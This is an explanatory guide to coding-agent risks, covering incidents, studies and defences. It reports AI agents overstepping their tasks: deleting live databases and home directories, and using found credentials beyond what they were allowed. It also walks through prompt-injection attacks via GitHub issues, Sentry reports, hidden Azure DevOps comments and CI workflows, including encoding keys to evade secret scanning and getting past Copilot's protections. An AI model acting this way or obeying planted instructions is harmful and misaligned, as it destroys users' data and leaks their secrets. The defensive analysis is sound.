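On 24 April 2026, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent's task concerned only the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It found an access credential in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, but the credential also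 allowed the agent to delete live data. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, Tom's Hardware confirmed. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the kind of request the agent used took effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since added the same delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a credential's access. Abdelwahab replies that more limited credentials existed, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

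According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules told the agent not to run destructive commands. When Lemkin and Crane asked their agents for an explanation, each agent produced an apology listing the rules it had broken. These apologies are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because a model generates such text in response to the question.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories in what the company called a handful of cases. The users had enabled Full Access mode and were running the agent without a sandbox. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder and deleted the real directory by mistake. Two developers complained that they had permanently lost files. The Decoder reported that OpenAI began adding safeguards and steering users toward safer modes in its documentation.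 The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also lists deleted business databases.

Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker's involvement. The list cannot show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many runs went well.

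### How often agents go beyond the task

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models overstep less, though not every release improves on the last. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, but still rarely. OpenAI also reports that on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards exceeded its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra still received flags for serious misbehavior, but about half as many as Sol. OpenAI adds that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest models reach outside a sandbox much less often than an earlier model.

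The wording of the request makes a large difference to how often an agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that held some junk and `.env.old`, the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything. Across a set of similar scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% when the request didn't state what the agent was allowed to do, and in none when it did.

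The rate of overstepping also depends on the host. Qu and colleagues found rates of 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, depending on the model, and only 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. But the highest rate in *SNARE* (2026), 57.2%, came from OpenHands with the model GLM-5, so a cautious host doesn't guarantee a low rate. Because that study searched for harmless tasks that provoke overstepping, its average of 19.5% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work.

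*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 operational tasks, such as closing issues and deleting old branches, with 32 wordings of each. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or too much 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. They did exactly what the user wanted in 67.9% of these runs when the request named the exact target, but in only 8.6% when it used a vague reference such as "the old one". Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could damage a shared or live system (64.0%) as when it could not (65.5%). Most of the models were small, and nobody approved their actions, so the figures do not predict how often a supervised agent causes damage.

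Newer models have the same weakness. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting branches. The table shows the share of requests in which the agent proposed an action outside its authority, with 32 requests per cell:

| How the request identified the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
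|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket it belonged to | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| By a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

A maintainer who wants the duplicates of ticket 412 closed should therefore list their numbers, which takes a few seconds.

### Safeguards and their costs

A sandbox that contains only the project confines a mistaken shell command to that project. It would have protected the home directories that GPT-5.6 deleted, and a sandbox without network access would have blocked the request to Railway. However, according to Anthropic, each new capability must be configured, and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Connectors may also act outside the sandbox, as they do in Codex.

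**Separate test data.** An agent that works on a copy of the database cannot delete live records, but someone has to keep the copy up to date. Invented data may lack the unusual cases that cause bugs. Real data avoids this problem but lets the agent read customers' records.

**Protected branches.** These cost the reviewer's time and protect nothing outside the repository.

**Dry runs.** A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. Many programs have no such option, so *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and reports the effects. In one test, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. In another, the requested database command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands because the user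 had requested them. The sandbox reports gave an automatic approver enough evidence to block them. The reports raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019, and the sandbox added about half a second per allowed command. A trial run needs a copy of whatever the command changes, which is hard to provide for an outside service.

**Backups the agent cannot reach.** The agent's credentials must not be able to delete the backups. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that cover the code, the conversation and connected databases, which makes it easy to undo a mistake. A team should still keep a copy elsewhere and practice restoring it. Backups take up storage, and restoring one erases any changes made since, so restoring a nightly backup can lose a day's bookings.

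**Spending limits.** A spending limit stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing step. If each attempt costs $0.50 and takes two minutes, the agent spends $120 in eight hours. A $10 limit would stop it after 40 minutes. The limit may interrupt a useful run halfway through a change. It would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took only one request.

**Approval before irreversible actions.** Each request interrupts someone, and the safeguard works only if that person reads it.

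### Whether a person in the loop is enough

In Anthropic's first count, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

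The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But real users also avoid prompts. Sixty-two percent have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Claude Code users look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents compared with 3% of the permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about design rather than safety, but they show that users read plans and sometimes disagree with them.

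An approval prompt also has to contain the information the decision depends on. The command that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone asked to approve the command might not have realized that the volume held the live database. A connector can use the protocol's confirmation request to show a clearer question, such as "Delete the live database and its backups?"

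Having a person approve every command is therefore not enough. People are more useful at a few points where they can see the consequences: the plan, the irreversible actions and the final review.

### Classifiers that replace prompts

Auto mode is Claude Code's built-in default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic explains that in this mode a classifier checks every action, including shell commands and connector calls, except for read-only tool calls and edits inside the project folder. A quick first stage passes most actions, and a second stage reasons about any that the first one flags.

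The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, so the reviewer still has to catch any tests the agent has weakened.

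Published error rates differ widely:

| Test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester experiment | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

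Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Yang and colleagues' rates are higher mainly because their tasks had unstated limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files. No checker could have taken those rules into account. Claude Code's checker also gave inconsistent results, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds. A stronger checker model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

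Stating the limits worked much better. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence on what the agent was allowed to change, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of the authorized ones. In 384 new runs with that sentence, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

The classifier blocks obviously dangerous commands much more reliably than a tired person does. In the tester experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

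Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because developers may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

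### Rules for ticket 412

A write is reversible if the maintainer can restore the earlier state without lasting harm. For ticket 412, the tools could have these rules:

| Type | Tool or command | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `issue_read`, `get_file_contents`, text search | Allow |
| Reversible write | Edits to `rows.py` and its test file | Allow in a separate copy of the repository |
| Reversible write | `create_branch`, and `push_files` to the new branch | Allow, with the main branch protected |
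| Reversible write | `create_pull_request` | Allow |
| Reversible write | `issue_write`, to close duplicates | Leave out unless the maintainer has listed the tickets |
| Irreversible write | `add_issue_comment` | Show the maintainer the text first |
| Irreversible write | `merge_pull_request` | Leave out; the maintainer merges |
| Irreversible write | `git reset --hard`, `git clean`, deleting untracked files | Block outside a disposable copy |
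| Irreversible write | Publishing a new version of the library | Give the agent no credential for it |

A maintainer can delete an agent's comment, but people may already have read it and acted on it. If a merge triggers a release, users may install it before anyone reverts the merge. The test command should run in a sandbox without credentials.

A tool's name is not enough to tell whether its effects are reversible. A push to a new branch is easy to undo, but a push to the main branch may start a release. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible when made from the dashboard but not when made through a direct request. As with `label_write`, the host has to check the arguments as well as the tool name, or the credential must not permit the dangerous cases.

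With these rules, the maintainer has only two things to approve for ticket 412: the text of the comment and the merge.

### Recovering after a mistake

If the agent does cause damage, the maintainer can limit it as follows:

1. Stop the run. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse while trying to fix it.
2. Revoke the credentials that the agent used or could have found.
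3. Work out what changed from the logs of the host and the affected service. The agent's summary may be wrong.
4. Ask the service provider what it can recover. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, and Railway recovered data that seemed lost to its customer.
5. Restore the backup to a separate place and compare it with the current data before replacing anything.
6. Remove the access that made the mistake possible before starting another run.

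For the CSV library, recovery is mostly simple. The maintainer can reopen a ticket, close a pull request or revert a merge. Git's reflog, a local record of earlier positions of a branch, can usually bring back a commit after a mistaken reset. It cannot restore uncommitted changes, so the maintainer should commit any unfinished work before letting an agent work in the same folder.

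## When a ticket or error report carries hostile instructions

An agent can also do damage by following hostile instructions that someone else has written. A stranger who comments on ticket 412 cannot push code to the CSV library or open the maintainer's private repositories, but the maintainer's agent reads the comment and may be able to do both.

### How a comment becomes an instruction

A language model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, so a maintainer's request and a stranger's comment on a ticket arrive together. The host marks where each part came from, but those markers are also tokens in the sequence. Training a model to give tool results less authority can also fail. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) states that a model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

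Databases have a similar problem with text that visitors type into web forms. Programmers solve it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. The models in coding agents have no separate channel for the text of a ticket or error report.

The agent cannot ignore every instruction in a ticket, since a useful bug report may ask the reader to run a certain test. It has to judge whether following an instruction serves the maintainer's request, and an attacker writes the text to mislead that judgment.

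Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem, in which a program with broad access misuses it on behalf of someone with less. Tickets differ from README files, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read. Any GitHub user can write a ticket, and the maintainers' own agents, which often hold credentials for the project, read it.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and has a way to send data out. The software developer Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft but not other harm. An agent without access to private data or the network can still close the wrong tickets or add a flaw to a fix.

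### A public issue that exposed private repositories

A demonstration on 26 May 2025 showed that GitHub's connector can meet all three conditions by itself. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and one public one, a Pacman game. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository asking for more information about the game's author. The account's user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

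The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the connector worked through the user's account, so the agent could also read the private repositories. It read them and opened a pull request on the public game's repository. The pull request named a private project and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the leak by checking each action, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

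The connector's code had no bug, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. In August 2025, GitHub announced that its hosted connector scans calls involving public repositories for secrets. The scan looks for things like access keys, so it would probably have missed the salary. Lockdown mode would have withheld the issue if a stranger had written it.

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped this leak, because the agent read from one repository and wrote to another, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

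### False error reports in Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A site that uses it includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone who copies the key can send them too. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how researchers used this to reach coding agents.

They sent false errors containing a section that was formatted like Sentry's own advice and recommended running a certain program. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved Sentry errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's connector and ran the program with the developer's permissions. An attacker's program could have stolen cloud keys, Git credentials and the addresses of private repositories.

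Tenet's program collected less. It looked for credentials in environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files and reported what it found to Tenet's server, according to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*. Tenet confirmed more than 100 cases in which agents ran the program, at organizations that included a Fortune 500 company, startups and independent developers. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations whose public keys would let an attacker submit a false report, though some of them may not use an agent to read reports.

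Tenet's most quoted figure is a success rate of 85%, and accounts differ on what it measured:

- The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives it for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in controlled tests.
- Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, links it to tests on more than 100 real targets.
- Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it for Claude Code alone.

None of them states the number of attempts, which greatly affects the figure's precision. If 17 of 20 attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. If 170 of 200 succeeded, the range would be 79% to 89%.

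The figure appears to be the share of tests in which an agent carried out the planted instruction. The chance that an attack on a given company would work also depends on whether anyone there asks an agent to handle Sentry errors. Tenet specializes in securing AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results. The 100 confirmed runs are better evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It instead blocked one specific string of text, which an attacker can get around by rewording the report. Sentry also pointed to safeguards on the model's side. Sentry has to accept reports from unknown browsers, but its connector could still show the agent which parts of a report an outsider may have written.

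### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

*Invisible Ink* (2026) describes an attack that the company Manifold Security published on 21 July 2026. It targets Microsoft's connector for Azure DevOps, a service that hosts code and tickets. The attacker opens a pull request and puts instructions in its description as an HTML comment. A developer who opens the pull request in a browser does not see the comment, but the connector gives the agent the full text.

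Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent then reviews the pull request with the developer's permissions. These permissions may cover projects that the attacker cannot open. In Manifold's demonstration, the agent could approve the pull request, read confidential wiki pages in a restricted project and post their contents as a comment for the attacker to read.

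Rankiteo's *Microsoft* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the finding but had no patch when the news appeared. Microsoft already used spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognize it as data, but applied it unevenly. Underhill notes that spotlighting is not a complete defense.

In all three cases, the agent used only access that its user already had:

| Case | Private data | Hostile text | Way out |
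|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The user's private repositories | An issue on a public repository | A pull request on that repository |
| Sentry | Credentials on the developer's machine | A false error report | A web request by the program the agent ran |
| Azure DevOps | Wiki pages in a restricted project | A hidden comment in a pull request | A visible comment |

A read-only Sentry connector would have made no difference, because the agent ran the program in its shell.

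### What people hide from view on GitHub

These attacks were all demonstrations by security companies. To find out what people actually post, Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They also took about 47.6 million items from an archive, including comments and reviews, dating back to August 2025, for a total of about 142.7 million.

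The search looked for HTML comments. After a filter removed the routine markers that bots leave, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text. Two language models then narrowed these down to 13,141. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's template for new issues or pull requests, which GitHub copies into each one. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, or about 16 findings per million items searched.

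| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims a ticket so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A developer asks Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting agents | 345 (15%) | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | An outsider asks a project's agent to reveal its credentials |

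Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets and 16 to make the agent do something else for the attacker. The other eight were meant to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already checked the issue.

One of the more elaborate attacks targeted Google's Gemini CLI. The visible part of the issue described a crash caused by special characters in an access key. The hidden part contained instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues. These named a tool the agent really has and told the agent to copy the job's access credential to a place where a later step might publish it. They also told the agent to encode the credential, which defeats GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

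Other attackers had also researched their targets. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project runs. Nineteen attacks (44%) were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Eleven others came from a single account, which posted the same bait issue in its own repositories, requiring agents to star and follow the account's work before fixing the issue. Without those eleven, the six companies' share rises to 59%.

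Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these because such a service can receive real secrets. They left out clearly labeled tests that could do no harm.

Most of the hidden text stays online. On 10 November 2026, the text of 34 attacks was still intact, in some cases on issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not stop an agent from reading it later, so a maintainer who finds such text should remove it.

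README files contained very few attacks. Among the two million repositories with the most stars, 107 had hidden text for agents in their README, and four of those had attacks. These were two attacks, each with a copy in a renamed repository. In one, the project's lead developer had told visiting agents to buy a cryptocurrency.

### Hidden markers that anyone can copy

The most common use of hidden comments, which the researchers had not expected, was as a shared notepad in projects that run several agents. In the project aidevops, an agent that wants a ticket posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that posted the first claim gets the ticket. Some other markers show which text agents should skip, and others send an issue to a particular Copilot agent.

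Between June and September 2026, this use rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, while attacks showed no clear trend.

The projects' own people wrote 94% of these markers, and their bots wrote another 3%. But a marker is ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. Forty-seven markers across ten projects record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. If an agent or script acts on such a marker without checking who posted it, an outsider could approve their own change.

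Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the projects check the author, and they found no attack that copied a real marker. They recommend accepting markers only from trusted accounts. For permissions, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

### Replaying the attacks

To see whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four simulated tools, including a shell. The researchers recorded the tool calls in a single response without running them. They then repeated the test with the HTML comments removed.

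| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed any of the attacks. It complied with eight of 43 (19%), one of them only partly. Seven of the eight targeted triage agents. It followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Projects often choose small, cheap models for triage because the agent runs on every new issue, so small models like Luna are the most likely to encounter these attacks.

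With the comments removed, no model carried out an injected instruction.

The test could understate or overstate the risk. The models gave only one response, so an attack that needs several steps had little chance to unfold. The researchers also wrote their own instructions for the agents, and a real project's setup may have more or fewer safeguards. Even with no successes in 43 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 7%.

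### Rare attacks and the projects they target

The census found one attack per 3.3 million items. A particular project's risk can be far from that average, because attackers choose their targets. Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks, and most of the other repositories on GitHub received none.

An attacker can also try again with almost no effort. Suppose a triage agent has an independent 19% chance of following each attack. The chance that at least one of four attacks succeeds is then 1 − 0.81⁴, or about 57%. One success may be enough to steal a credential that can change the project's code, which would affect everyone who installs it. The CSV library is a less likely target than Gemini CLI, but its maintainer should consider what the agent could leak as well as how rare attacks are.

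The census also excludes instructions written in plain sight, such as those in Invariant Labs' issue. It leaves out private repositories, commit messages, code, instruction files and other services such as Sentry and Azure DevOps. In issues and comments, it covers only text hidden in HTML comments, not text hidden in other ways. This probably matters little, since HTML comments accounted for 105 of the 107 README findings. The bigger gap is in comments, because the archive captures only a small part of GitHub's activity. In August 2026, it held about 2% of the issues that the researchers collected directly.

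The models that screened the text may also have missed some attacks, so 43 is a minimum.

### Training models to resist

The replay suggests that it helps to train models to distrust instructions in tool results. Four recent models resisted every attack, while in 2025 Claude 4 Opus followed the instructions in a fairly simple attack by Invariant Labs.

But the replay used fixed texts, and an attacker who knows which model a project uses can keep rewriting the text until it works. Tenet's attack was also harder to recognize than a comment claiming to override the agent's instructions, because it looked like advice on how to fix an error, which developers expect from an error tracker.

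A model that resists hostile instructions can still leave the legitimate task undone, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. An attacker could use this to keep a triage system from sorting an issue. Even with the hidden text removed, six of the Claude Opus 5.5 runs ended without an answer, apparently because of something in the visible text.

Tenet's agents ran the program even when their instructions included a warning to ignore untrusted data.

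### Filtering what the agent reads and sends

Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in the replay, but it would also remove the 1,519 markers that projects use to direct their own agents, along with the notes that restrict contributors' agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that hidden text from outsiders is removed and hidden text from the project's members and bots is kept.

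Such a filter would have removed at least 29 of the 43 attacks. It would have missed the 11 bait issues, whose author owned the repositories. An agent that works on other people's projects should therefore treat their owners as outsiders too. Blocking new accounts would help very little. Among the attackers' accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, and only two were less than a month old.

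Filters based on content make many mistakes. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases, and 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false alarms. Many of these came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defenses against it.

A language model also did poorly. Of the 5,251 items the researchers reviewed, the stronger screening model had labeled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those were. Blocking every item with this label would have stopped about 31 other items for each attack and let 11 attacks through. The model was given only the title and the hidden text, so one also given the author and the visible text might do better.

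A filter can also check what an agent sends out, as GitHub's scan for secrets does for calls involving public repositories. The scan can stop an agent from pasting a recognizable access key into a comment, but private facts such as a salary are harder to detect because they have no fixed format. An attacker may also tell the agent to encode a key before sending it, as in the attack on Gemini CLI.

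### Showing people the raw text

Hidden comments work because the maintainer and the agent read different versions of the same ticket. A host could show the maintainer everything it is about to give the model, with the hidden parts highlighted. Until it does, a maintainer can print the raw text of ticket 412 and its comments before starting the agent:

```
gh issue view 412 --json body,comments \
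  --jq '.body, .comments[].body'
```

HTML comments begin with `<!--` in this output. Many are harmless, such as the guidance in a form for new issues, so the maintainer should look for text that addresses an agent or asks for something unrelated to the bug.

This takes a few seconds for one ticket but is not practical for 200. An automatic triage agent may also read a ticket before any person does. Checking the raw text also helps only when the instructions are hidden. Tenet's false errors looked like Sentry's usual advice, so a developer who opened one could have detected the attack only by asking why an error report recommended an unfamiliar program.

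### Separating reading from acting

Instead of trying to recognize hostile text, a team can limit what the text is able to influence. One model reads the ticket without any tools or credentials and fills in a form. A second agent, which can change things, sees only the form. For triage, the form could have these fields:

- type: bug, feature or question
- affected part: import, export or documentation
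- possible duplicate: a ticket number or nothing

Ordinary software checks that each answer is one of the permitted values. A hostile comment can then cause a wrong label, but it can't pass a command to the second agent.

To fix ticket 412, the second agent also has to know about the missing final newline. If the form has a free-text field for such details, the first model may copy the attacker's instructions into it. SecurityWeek reported a follow-up by Tenet in which Sentry's own AI agent adopted a false fix and passed it to a coding agent, which ran the attacker's code.

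A form with fixed answers still needs care if one of the answers grants permission. Several attacks in the census were attempts to make a triage agent report that an issue had passed its check. Nakibly and Babo advise never letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate.

The maintainer can also read the ticket and restate it for the agent. The restated version of ticket 412 contains the example and the expected result but none of the strangers' text. This works well for a few important tickets, although it takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

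If the agent has to read the original, its access should be narrow for the whole run. The three cases show that no single limit is enough:

| Defense | GitHub issue | Sentry report | Azure DevOps comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove HTML comments | No effect; the text was visible | No effect; the text was visible | Removes the instructions |
| Limit the credential to one repository or project | Prevents the leak | Little effect; the program could search the whole machine | Prevents the leak |
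| Run shell commands in a sandbox without credentials or network access | No effect; the agent used the connector | Prevents the leak | No effect; the agent used the connector |
| Ask a person to approve each call | Works if the person reads the call | Works if the person questions the program | Works if the person reads the call |

For ticket 412, the maintainer can combine the library's read-only credential with such a sandbox. The library is public, so the agent then has nothing private to leak. A hostile comment could still influence the code, so the reviewer should trace each unexpected change back to the ticket and find out who asked for it.

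## Running agents automatically on issues and pull requests

Projects run agents automatically to label new issues and review pull requests. A maintainer who starts an agent by hand can read the ticket first. In an unattended run, a stranger can start the agent by filing a ticket, and the maintainer may not look at the ticket or the agent's work until the agent has posted its answer. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These actions are ready-made steps for running an agent in GitHub Actions.

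### From an event to a public comment

A workflow is a file in the repository that tells GitHub Actions which jobs to run and when. Suppose the CSV library has a workflow that answers new issues. Filing ticket 412 would start the following sequence:

1. **The event fires.** GitHub looks for workflows that list new issues as a trigger.
2. **A CI job starts.** It runs on a temporary virtual machine called a runner. A checkout step usually copies the repository onto it.
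3. **The job receives credentials.** GitHub issues an access credential for the repository, named `GITHUB_TOKEN`, with the permissions that the workflow requests. The workflow can also pass on secrets that the owner has stored, such as a key for the model provider.
4. **The agent reads the submission.** The action adds the ticket's title and body to the context, along with the workflow's instructions, and the agent loop begins.
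5. **The agent writes.** It posts a comment, adds a label or opens a pull request. In a simple set-up, it does this in the same job and with the same credentials.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a job normally shares one level of trust. A misled agent can therefore look for the credentials from step 3 and publish them in step 5.

Outsiders usually submit pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub withholds the stored secrets from runs on a fork's changes if the trigger is `pull_request`, but makes them available if it is `pull_request_target`. Isbarov and colleagues call `pull_request_target` the natural choice for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work.

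### How attackers reached the credentials

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack named Comment and Control, which worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Two researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped Guan find it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacker puts instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment, and these make the agent publish a stolen credential on GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that the attacker therefore needs no server to receive it.

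In the Gemini case, the agent posted its own model key on a public issue, and Google paid a bounty of $1,337. The Copilot agent had three extra protections: removal of credentials from its environment, secret scanning and network restrictions. Guan got past all three, according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster. A firewall alone would not have been enough, because an agent that works on GitHub issues has to reach GitHub.

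Microsoft found a related gap in Claude Code Action. Shell commands ran in a sandbox without credentials, but the tool for reading files ran outside it and could open a system file containing the model key. In a test issue, Microsoft presented its request for the key as a compliance review and asked the model to alter the key before printing it. The model complied, and GitHub's secret scanner did not recognize the altered key. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

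An attacker may not need a credential. Microsoft also describes an issue in a fork of a large documentation project, where an agent could search files, read them and open pull requests. The issue looked like a feature request, but it led the agent to propose a page with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if someone had merged it. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test the method.

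The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, reached people who install its software. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's post-mortem as an example of attackers combining prompt injection with cache poisoning and credential theft. A CI cache stores files between runs so that jobs don't have to download them again. If a job that strangers can influence shares a cache with the job that publishes releases, an attacker can plant a file there that steals the publishing credential when the release job loads it, even though the first job never had that credential.

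### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows left public preview on 28 October 2026. It is now available on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The owner describes the task in a Markdown file with a settings header, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary workflow. GitHub designed the product assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it should not. The product has a separate job for each kind of write.

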